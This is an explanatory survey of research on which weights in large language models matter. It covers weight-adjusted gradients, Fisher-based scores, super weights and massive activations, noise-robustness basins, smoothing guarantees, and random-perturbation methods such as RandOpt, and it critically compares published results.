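The cheapest score for a parameter is its magnitude, |θᵢ|, which requires no data. It ignores the size of the input that the weight multiplies. The gradient ∂L/∂θᵢ takes the input into account, but not how far the weight would move if someone deleted it. Multiplying the two covers both. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, study this product under the name WAG:

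WAGᵢ = −θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ

Deleting a weight changes it by −θᵢ, so WAGᵢ is an estimate, based only on the slope, of how much deletion raises the loss. It also gives the effect of small percentage changes. For example, making the weight 1% larger lowers the loss by about 0.01 × WAGᵢ. Rescaling layers doesn't affect the score, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. A single gradient computation is enough to calculate the score for every parameter in the model.

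Pruning researchers have long used this product, usually as an intermediate approximation. Optimal Brain Damage (1989) adds curvature and scores a weight by ½Hᵢᵢθᵢ², and Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992) uses the full Hessian instead of its diagonal. All of these methods extrapolate from the trained parameter values, and deleting a weight is often too large a change for the extrapolation to be accurate.

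Datta and colleagues deleted the parameters with the highest WAG scores from LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, then tested the models on coding, school mathematics and common sense. In LLaMA3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 parameters, or 0.5 in every million, brought scores on most of the tests close to zero. Deleting the same number chosen by weight or gradient alone lowered scores much less. After 8,000 parameters were deleted by WAG score, Qwen3-4B answered a word problem by endlessly repeating the name of the boy in it. It still solved the problem when the same number were deleted by weight or gradient alone. Most of the parameters selected by WAG were in the last layers.

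Deleting the parameters with the most negative WAG scores also made the models collapse, although the slope implies that deleting them should lower the loss. So the score seems to identify parameters that matter, but not to predict the effect of deleting them. Datta and colleagues explain the collapse by a theorem that WAG gives the most damaging direction for small percentage changes, but deletion is a 100% change, which the theorem doesn't cover.

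WAG's advantage was smaller in a gentler test. Datta and colleagues compressed most of each model to four bits, kept the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of weight groups at sixteen bits, and measured the share of coding problems the model solved at the first attempt. LLaMA3.2-3B averaged 35.2% with WAG, 34.8% with Optimal Brain Surgeon, an older curvature method, 29.7% with magnitude, and 29.2% with a random choice. The standard error of the WAG figure was 1.6 points, so WAG clearly beat magnitude but not Optimal Brain Surgeon. On Gemma3-12B, all four methods were within one point of each other.

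### Fisher information and FI

When a model is well trained, the average gradient is close to zero because different examples pull a weight in opposite directions. Fisher information avoids this cancellation by squaring before averaging:

Fᵢᵢ = average of (∂ log P(y) / ∂θᵢ)²

where y is an output drawn from the model's own predictions. A small change δ to the weight shifts the output distribution by about ½Fᵢᵢδ², measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. Squaring requires a separate gradient for each sampled output, so this costs more than WAG. It counts every shift equally, including harmless ones, and it depends on the scale of the weights, just as the Hessian does.

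Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, build a scale-free measure on top of it, which they call FI, for first-order local influence. Let f be −log P of the answer the model currently prefers, and F the Fisher matrix of the parameters in question. Then

FI = ∇fᵀ F⁻¹ ∇f

This is the largest squared change in f per squared unit of distance, where distance again means how far the output distribution moves. Dai and colleagues prove that smooth changes of coordinates don't alter this value. In large models F usually has no inverse, so they first discard the directions that have no effect on the output. To save computation, they also compare only the relevant answers, such as A to D in a multiple-choice test, instead of the whole vocabulary.

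For a single weight, the formula reduces to (∂f/∂θᵢ)² / Fᵢᵢ, and here the invariance is a drawback. Suppose changing one weight moves every log-probability 100 times as far as the same change to another weight. The numerator and denominator are both 10,000 times larger for the first weight, so the two weights get the same FI. Taken literally, the score reflects how much of a weight's effect falls on the preferred answer, but not how large the effect is. Only experiments can show whether high-FI weights are sensitive.

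Experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that removing the weights with the highest FI often does more damage than removing random ones. They set weights to zero in Qwen2 and Llama models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. On geography questions, removing the 1% of weights with the highest FI from a Qwen2 model could push its accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, while removing a random 5% changed little. The gap was less consistent on free-text answers, which they scored by word overlap with the intact model's answers (1.0 is a perfect match). With 6% of weights removed, Qwen2-7B scored 0.09 when the weights were chosen by FI and 0.41 when they were chosen at random, but Llama2-13B scored 0.52 and 0.59. Random removal also gave erratic results, with Llama2-13B scoring 0.43 with 8% removed and 0.68 with 10%.

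One percent of a seven-billion-parameter model is 70 million weights, compared with the 1,500 that disabled LLaMA3.2-3B. The two experiments used different models and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but WAG found a far smaller set of damaging weights than any Dai and colleagues report for FI.

### Deletion, and whether large weights matter most

All these scores only estimate what a real change would do. One can measure the effect of deleting a weight by removing it and running the model again, but at one second per test, testing seven billion weights would take more than 200 years. Yu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, avoid this search by using spikes in the activations to locate super weights, but their method works only for parameters that produce such spikes. Deleting weights one at a time also misses a weight if another weight can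 take over its function.

Small networks make the exhaustive approach more practical. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied it to three image classifiers, the small, early LeNet-5 and the larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight. They ranked the weights by magnitude and by the accuracy lost when each was deleted, then compared the top tenth of each ranking. The two groups shared at most about 25% of their weights. Unrelated rankings would share 10%, so magnitude is a weak indicator of a weight's importance.

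As a group, the largest weights mattered far more than randomly chosen ones. Adding or subtracting the same constant across the top tenth lowered the two ResNets' accuracy by 16 to 45 percentage points, compared with 2 to 11 for a random tenth. Multiplying or dividing lowered it even more, by up to 79 points, but the test's design partly explains this, because multiplication changes large weights the most.

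Chen, Yin and colleagues then deleted each tenth of the weights in turn and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. The ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the top one. Without that tenth, they stayed at chance level on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Deleting smaller groups showed that the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights.

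The overlap result is the weaker part of the study. Deleting one weight from a ResNet changes its accuracy by about as much as chance does, so the importance ranking is partly noise, and noise alone would lower the overlap. Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the ranking most reliable for LeNet. They report no error estimates. The group results involve much larger effects and support a narrower claim, that a small share of the largest weights is hard to replace while most large weights are not.

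### Proving that a change is harmless

A certificate is a proof that every change within some region of parameter space leaves a prediction the same, so it can rule out harmful changes that nobody has tried, which testing can't do. The margin bound of Evans and Tanner is one such certificate, and it also covers other ways of measuring the size of a change. The prediction can't switch if no weight moves by more than margin / (2K), where K now limits how fast the scores can change relative to the largest change in any one weight. This version suits rounding, which limits how far each weight moves but not the total length of the change.

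This method's weak point is its dependence on K. If K is too high, the certified region shrinks and excludes many harmless changes. If K is estimated from samples and the estimate is too low, the guarantee doesn't hold. Smoothing doesn't need K, because it derives a bound from the model's average score under random noise.

Evans and Tanner's certificate also covers only one input at a time. Proving a property for every permitted input is much harder, even when the weights stay fixed. For ReLU networks, an exact verifier must either find an input that pushes the output above a threshold or prove that none exists, which in the worst case is as hard as solving large logic puzzles. There was some reason to hope that noise in the weights would make verification easier, because noise has this effect on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning problems. The method is slow on specially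 constructed cases, but these depend on exact coincidences between numbers, so adding a little noise to them makes it fast on average.

Soltanalian proved that no ReLU verifier can be always correct and fast on average for every noisy network unless a randomised algorithm can solve every problem in NP quickly and with few errors. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists think that no algorithm can solve them all this way. Given such a verifier, one could encode any of these problems as one of his networks, add noise, run the verifier with a time limit of 100 times its average running time, and read off the solution. The noise almost never changes the answer, the time limit cuts the verifier off at most 1% of the time, and imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most another 1% to the chance of failure.

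The theorem applies even to networks with one hidden layer whose neurons have at most three inputs each, but it describes the worst case, and typical trained networks may be easier to verify. Certifying a whole region of weights for all inputs at once is at least as hard as certifying a single setting of the weights, so the same worst-case difficulty applies to exact guarantees of that kind.

| Measure | Question it answers | Size of change it covers |
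|---|---|---|
| Noise test | typical change | the chosen σ |
| Hessian trace | typical change | very small |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | worst change | very small |
| Search within a radius | worst change, possibly underestimated | the chosen radius |
| Certificate | worst change, possibly overestimated | up to the proven limit |
| Magnitude | single parameter, as a rough guess | none in particular |
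| WAG, Fisher information, FI | single parameter | very small, though people use them to choose deletions |
| Deletion | single parameter | complete removal |

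## How much change can a large language model absorb?

Chen and colleagues added random noise to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model to find out how wide the basins of nearly constant scores are.

Four benchmarks represent different abilities. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, represents basic language ability. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model handles safely.

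For each graph, they drew a random direction δ, with an independent standard Gaussian number for every weight, and tested the model at θ + αδ for a series of values of α. Since the entries of δ have a standard deviation of 1, α is the same thing as the noise level σ. Other directions gave nearly identical results. In Qwen2.5-7B, safety stayed at exactly 1.00 up to a noise level of 0.001, and mathematics and MMLU stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. Coding was the first ability to fail:

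| Noise level | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

Scores stay the same only near the centre of the basin, although Chen and colleagues describe scores inside it as "literally unchanged". At 0.003, which they give as the basin's size, the coding score has fallen by eight points.

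The width of the basin varies by ability and by model. Coding has a narrower basin than basic language ability in both Llama and Qwen, while in the Mistral model safety has the narrow basin. Easier tests tend to have wider basins. For example, MMLU has a wider basin than GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Three models that also accept images showed the same pattern, with the widest basins for reading text in a picture and narrower ones for reasoning about charts.

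### Larger models have wider basins

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on six Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's scores fell smoothly as noise increased, with no level stretch. The basin was clear at seven billion parameters and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion. Because the 32-billion model also has over four times as many weights, noise twice as strong makes the total change to its weights about four times as long as in the seven-billion model.

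All six models belong to one family, and the larger ones also do better on the tests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of skill. A model that scores the right answer above the others by a larger margin should tolerate more noise, whatever its size. Chen and colleagues also saw the basin widen during the pretraining of a small model of fixed size.

To test whether results from a few random directions hold across a space with seven billion dimensions, Chen and colleagues sampled 100,000 directions for Qwen2.5-7B and measured safety on AdvBench. They counted a direction as safe only if the safety score didn't change at all. Using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for repeated yes/no trials, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions are safe at σ = 0.01, and over 65% at σ = 0.02.

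The number of dimensions doesn't weaken this result. As in an opinion poll, precision depends on the number of draws, and with 100,000 draws the margin of error for an estimate near 90% is about a quarter of a percentage point.

The stated noise levels are harder to accept because they conflict with other parts of the study. Elsewhere, the same model's safety score is constant only up to 0.001, and the test description gives 0.003 as the highest α. The study also gives both 0.003 and 0.03 as the noise level at which the average safety score stays above 0.9. Dividing the test's noise levels by ten would remove the conflict, but Chen and colleagues don't mention a tenfold error. Until someone resolves this, 0.001 is a safer figure than 0.01 for the noise that leaves safety unchanged in most directions.

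### Does pass-or-fail marking create the basin?

The benchmarks mark each answer as right or wrong, which can hide gradual damage. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on likelihood instead, the curve for Qwen2.5-7B was smooth and had no basin.

Marking a whole solution as right or wrong can turn a gradual increase in noise into a sudden drop in score. Suppose a solution has 100 steps at which one wrong token would spoil it, and at each of them the right token leads the next most likely token by the same margin. Noise in the weights shifts that lead by a random amount, independently at each step, with a standard deviation proportional to σ. When this standard deviation is a quarter of the margin, the chance of a wrong token at any one step is about 1 in 30,000, and the whole solution is right 99.7% of the time. At a third of the margin it is right 87% of the time, and at half the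 margin only 10%. This would also help explain why coding, which needs long and exact answers, fails before multiple choice does.

Chen and colleagues agree that choosing the most probable token contributes to the basin's shape, but argue that it isn't the whole explanation. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack into a government database, then put the same request to nine copies with noise added to their weights. Every copy always chose its most probable token, so only the noise could change the answer. All nine refused, but in different words, and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

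This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that noise inside the basin is too weak to change any token. A few tokens could still matter while the rest vary freely, as in the example above. The evidence also comes from only one prompt, and a refusal can be worded in many ways.

The loss of a smaller model is better evidence that the basin is more than an effect of marking. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters in the ordinary way and measured its loss on web text as they added noise. The last row below shows what the quadratic formula, ½σ² × trace(H), gives when fitted to the rise at σ = 0.01.

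| Noise level | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.29 | 3.68 | 4.62 | 7.41 |
| Quadratic formula | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 4.03 |

The formula fits up to 0.01 but accounts for only about a third of the rise at 0.025. So the loss has no sharp edge, but it does rise slowly at first and then much faster than the curvature at the trained weights would suggest. Pass-or-fail marking exaggerates a contrast that is already there. (The noise levels aren't comparable with those for Qwen2.5-7B, since the same σ can be a different proportion of the weights in different models.)

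### The worst direction

Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction by adjusting δ with gradient steps that raised the loss at θ + αδ. The same three models lost all four abilities at the smallest step tested in that direction. A model with a wide basin can therefore still lose its abilities after a small change to its weights, and the worst direction is just as harmful whether over 90% or 99.9999% of directions are safe. The smallest harmful change remains unknown, because the search tested no shorter steps.

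### How much can be proved?

Smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It applies to the average score under noise,

G(θ) = average of S(θ + ε), with ε drawn from Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

where S is a benchmark score between 0 and 1. Suppose fine-tuning, or anything else, moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁, a distance d. Then

G(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(θ₀)) − d/σ)

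Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Earlier researchers had used this theorem for changes to a model's inputs, and Chen and colleagues apply it to changes to the weights. The theorem requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds however sensitive the network is to its parameters.

For the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, they use σ = 0.003 and a smoothed score of 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guarantee works out as follows:

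| Length of the change, d | d/σ | 1.28 − d/σ | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| about 0.0038 | 1.28 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | −2.05 | 0.02 |

Random noise with σ = 0.003 on each of seven billion weights has a length of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 251. The model scores 0.9 on average after random changes of this size, but the guarantee falls to 0.5 for a chosen change about 65,000 times shorter.

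The theorem has to cover the worst-case model with the same smoothed score. In that model, a flat boundary in parameter space separates a score of 1 from a score of 0, and the trained weights lie about 0.0038 from the boundary, on the side that scores 1. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is 0.003 regardless of the number of dimensions. About 10% of noise draws cross the boundary, so the smoothed score is 0.9. Moving the weights 0.0038 towards the boundary puts them on it, and half of all draws then score 0. The formula gives exactly this result, so improving the guarantee requires knowing more about the model than its average score under noise.

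A wider basin wouldn't close the gap. The guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.28σ, and the noise has length σ√n for n weights, so a larger σ increases both in the same proportion. Raising the smoothed score from 0.9 to 0.999 doesn't help much either, since it extends the distance only from 1.28σ to 3.09σ.

The guarantee covers hardly any of the changes people make. Deleting one weight with a value of 0.03 moves the weights a distance of 0.03, about eight times the distance at which the guarantee falls to a half. The shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved the weights by 0.071. The guarantee also applies to the average over noisy copies of the model, so the original without noise could do worse.

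Typical robustness is therefore far greater than noise tests can prove. The proof's caution doesn't explain the whole gap, because the search found destructive directions. The typical figure is more relevant for accidental changes unrelated to the model's weak directions. If someone has chosen a change to do harm, only a guarantee or a thorough search is informative, and the guarantee covers only very small changes.

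### Can random changes improve a model?

Small random changes to a model's parameters can raise its score as well as lower it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) claim that large pretrained models have so many improved versions nearby in parameter space that random guessing can find them. They define solution density as the probability that adding Gaussian noise to the parameters raises a model's score on a task by at least a margin m. To measure it, they made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, using noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.005.

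The share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original grew with model size. Between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, it rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Large models evidently tolerate this much noise on these tasks, but in the basin study the same noise level halved Qwen2.5-7B's coding score.

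The figures are weaker evidence that improvements are common. If noise flipped a few answers at random and helped as often as it hurt, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original. The share of copies that gained at least 5% also rose steadily with model size, which is stronger evidence.

Gan and Isola also argue that the improved copies are specialists. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and found that the rankings agreed less in larger models, so a copy that was good at one task was less likely to be good at the others. Chance could also produce this pattern. Noise seriously damages a small model, which lowers all of a copy's scores together and makes the rankings agree. The damage to a large model is slight, so a copy's rank may depend mostly on which answers happened to change between right and wrong, and those changes needn't be related from one task to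 another.

RandOpt makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model with σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, tests each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50, and takes a majority vote of their answers. It raised Qwen2.5-3B from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K, while PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, reached 83.1% and 83.2% with the same amount of training computation. On Countdown, RandOpt raised Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 63.6%.

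The comparison favours RandOpt because it had 50 votes per question, while PPO and GRPO had one answer. The best single copy did much worse than the vote, and voting also improved the reinforcement-learning methods. Many of the gains were also superficial. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 19.0% of the questions became correct only because the new answer was in the required format, while 12.3% became correct because the number changed from wrong to right. Another 0.7% went from right to wrong.

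Pretraining seems essential to RandOpt. The method didn't improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters and scored almost zero when it started from untrained networks. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect of pretraining in a small network that continues curves. When they trained it on a mixture of sine waves, straight lines, square waves and other shapes, 1,000 noisy copies of it produced varied continuations, and some fitted a given straight line better than the original network did. In an untrained network, small perturbations hardly changed the output. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, which left little to improve.

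### Do the gains come from the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains but found that they don't depend on searching the full weight space. Adding noise to a single layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct recovered much of the improvement on Countdown. Adding noise to only one component of the first layer still recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

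Dufour and colleagues then ran a test that left every weight unchanged. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. They drew one random number per vocabulary token and added the same numbers to the logits at every step and for every question. Each list of numbers defines one "copy" of the model, with a constant preference for some tokens over others. They selected the best 50 copies and took a vote among their answers, as in RandOpt.

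The table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct as percentages of correct answers. The last column shows a still simpler method, which draws 50 answers from the unchanged model with ordinary random sampling and takes a vote among all of them.

| Task | Unchanged model | Noise on weights | Noise on logits | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
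| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

On reasoning tasks, noise on the logits did as well with 1,000 copies to choose from as noise on the weights did with 5,000. Across four model sizes, it was more accurate in 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning task, and within 0.6 points in the other two. It usually did worse on programming, stories and chemistry. When both methods had 5,000 copies, the difference was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Noise on the logits was significantly better in three combinations, all with reasoning tasks, and significantly worse in three with other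 kinds of task.

The two kinds of noise can have similar effects because both shift the logits from which the model chooses tokens. For small σ, noise in the weights shifts each logit by approximately the sum, over all weights, of the noise on each weight times the logit's sensitivity to that weight. The match isn't exact, because noise in the weights shifts the logits differently for different inputs, while Dufour and colleagues used the same shift every time.

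According to Dufour and colleagues, noise makes the answers vary, selection removes unreliable copies, and voting cancels many of the remaining errors. Selection matters most in weaker models, where plain sampling and voting falls further behind. They claim only that the gains don't require useful structure around the trained weights, not that no such structure exists. RandOpt is therefore good evidence that models keep working under noise of up to 0.003 on every weight, as the basin experiments also found, but poor evidence that better models are common near the trained one.

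In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer an explanation that attributes more of the improvement from fine-tuning to the pretrained model. They studied 18 language models on 26 benchmarks using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small trained correction to each weight matrix. They split each correction's effect into a part that is the same for all inputs and a part that varies with the input. The constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks.

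Gröger and colleagues then trained only a constant shift, one vector per layer that the model adds to the residual stream for every input. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, which trains far more parameters. Because a constant shift contains no information about any particular question, they conclude that the original model already had the ability and needed only the shift to use it. They argue that this also explains neural thickets, because random noise can produce such a shift.

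Part of their data supports the link. LoRA corrections with random weights also moved different inputs in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.84 between each input's movement and the shared one (1 would mean the same direction). That fits the finding that a fixed shift in the logits can replace noise in the weights. But the random corrections had a cosine of only 0.06 with the trained shift, so they rarely move inputs in the direction that training would. The success of trained shifts therefore doesn't show that useful random ones are common, and sampling and voting remain the simpler explanation for most of RandOpt's gains on strong models.

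## Why can one weight among billions be indispensable?

The super weight of Llama-7B is a single number in the third of the model's 32 layers. Yu and colleagues set only this weight to zero and gave the model seven tests of reading, science and common sense. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, not far above the roughly 30% expected from guessing. They then restored the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest of the other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight. Average accuracy fell by less than one point.

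| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight deleted, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 | 476 |

In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage without being given answer options. WikiText-2 is text from Wikipedia, and C4 is text from the web. Deleting the super weight raises the loss on WikiText-2 by 5.4, while deleting the 7,000 other weights raises it by 0.07.

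Without the super weight, the model assigns more probability to stopwords, such as "the", and punctuation, which can appear almost anywhere. Over 500 prompts, the average probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the full stop's rose about fivefold and the comma's about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight removed, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

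### How the weight produces a massive activation

The super weight belongs to a down-projection matrix. If xₖ is the activation of neuron k, the matrix's update to coordinate i of the residual stream is

yᵢ = W[i, 1]x₁ + W[i, 2]x₂ + W[i, 3]x₃ + …

For most coordinates, many terms of moderate size add up or cancel. In Llama-7B, however, neuron 7003 becomes extremely active on one token, typically the first, and W[3968, 7003] is also large. Their product is so much bigger than the other terms that

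y₃₉₆₈ ≈ W[3968, 7003] × x₇₀₀₃

W[3968, 7003] is the super weight, and y₃₉₆₈ is a massive activation. Skip connections carry this activation through the later layers, whose updates are too small to change it much. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, the activation shrank by 75%.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the neuron's large activation in Llama-2-7B further back, to attention. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, while each later token receives a weighted average of several tokens' values. Averaging evens out differences; for example, the mean of 100 independent numbers has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single one. The first token's vector therefore varies more than the others after attention, and the MLP block responds to it differently.

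In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of an up-projection and a gate. Neuron 7890 in the second layer of Llama-2-7B has unusually large weights in both. The first token's vector aligns with the gate's weights and opens it, and the up-projection is also very large. On later tokens, the gate stays nearly closed or the up-projection is small. Most of this neuron's down-projection weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one to coordinate 2533. Yu and colleagues list the super weight of Llama-2-7B at row 2533, column 7890 of the down-projection matrix, so two groups found the same weight by different methods.

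Li and colleagues tested the first step of this explanation by preventing a token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token. It began to attract heavy attention, as the first token normally does. Amplifying the difference between the token's attention output and the average output had the same effect, but scaling up the whole output vector did not. The first token therefore attracts heavy attention only because it has no earlier tokens to average with.

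The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar chain as the general pattern, but this chain doesn't explain every case. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Salzmann found that tokens later in a text can also acquire very large vectors, though by a different route through the network.

### How much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation?

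Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight and manually restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy recovered to about 50%, which they describe as regaining 42% of the lost accuracy.

That figure may be too high. After the restoration, the scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. On the other five tests, the restoration recovered only about 31% of the combined drop in scores. It had even less effect on perplexity, which fell from 1,211 to 721 on WikiText-2. That reversed about a tenth of the rise in log perplexity, and the proportion is the same on C4.

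Most of the damage therefore seems to reach the output in some other way. The super weight may also matter for ordinary tokens. It multiplies neuron 7003's activation on every token, and restoring one massive value doesn't repair the values for the other tokens.

### Finding super weights

Yu and colleagues find super weights by working backward from the inputs and outputs of the down-projections. They run one prompt through the model and record the largest input and the largest output of every down-projection. In Llama-7B, the largest input stands out only in the third layer, where it belongs to neuron 7003. The largest output also spikes in that layer, at coordinate 3968. The input gives the weight's column and the output gives its row, so the super weight is at row 3968, column 7003 of that layer's down-projection matrix. They then delete this weight and repeat the procedure until no large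 spikes remain.

Most of the models examined have no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. All the super weights are in down-projections, usually in early layers. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have theirs in the same places as the original models.

A method that uses one prompt might find weights that matter only for that prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked this by running 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, a small open model. The same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on every passage. Some of the nine may not be super weights, since a weight can produce a spike without being indispensable, but the spikes depend much more on the model than on the text.

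### Do all language models have super weights?

Subramanian and colleagues also repeated the deletion test on ten models. In five of them, they deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five collapsed.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
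| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. OLMo-7B could no longer predict ordinary text but still answered most of the questions correctly, because multiple-choice accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the options.

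Subramanian and colleagues had no published super-weight coordinates for the other five models, so they deleted the two largest weights in the down-projections instead. This had no measurable effect on Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct or any of the three Llama models (3.2-1B, 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B-Instruct). They conclude in their abstract that the damage from deleting super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

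The test doesn't show this, though it may be true. A super weight need not be among the two largest weights. Llama-7B has weights larger than its super weight, and deleting 7,000 other large weights hardly harmed the model, so the same test could have missed its super weight. Subramanian and colleagues accept in their discussion that magnitude alone doesn't identify super weights and that the spike method may find weights their ranking missed.

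A better rule compares a weight with the others that leave the same neuron. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for matrix columns whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times the median. This rule recovered the published super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B without running the models. Applying it, or the spike method, to the five unaffected models would be a fairer test.

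Some models may nevertheless depend less on any single coordinate. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, which fills in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. LLaDA-8B has one coordinate that stays extremely large at every position in the text, and removing it made the model repeat the same tokens endlessly. Removing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly. In that model, the five largest coordinates are similar in size, and which one is largest varies by layer.

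### What massive activations do

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who first described them in 2024, found that setting them to zero badly damaged the models, but replacing each with its average over many texts made a negligible difference (recounted in Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*). They thus act as fixed biases, constants that the network adds regardless of the input.

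Zeroing a few of a model's top activations can sharply reduce its accuracy, while zeroing the same number of random ones does little. When Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the top four activations in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%. Zeroing four random activations left it at 63.7%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the top six lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones lowered it only to 40.6%.

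The best-known effect of this constant is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention although its content is irrelevant. The weights that an attention head gives to the available tokens must sum to one, even when none of those tokens is relevant. A massive activation gives the first token a key that matches many different queries, so the surplus attention goes there. Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that the sink is useful because it limits how much attention mixes the tokens' vectors in each layer, and too much mixing would make the vectors hard to tell apart.

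A massive activation can produce a constant key because the network rescales each token's vector before each component, dividing it by its typical size. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. The large coordinate accounts for 99.6% of the squared length, so the rescaled vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the other 4,095 contain, and the next attention layer computes nearly the same key. If the large coordinate falls to 250, it still accounts for 94% of the squared length.

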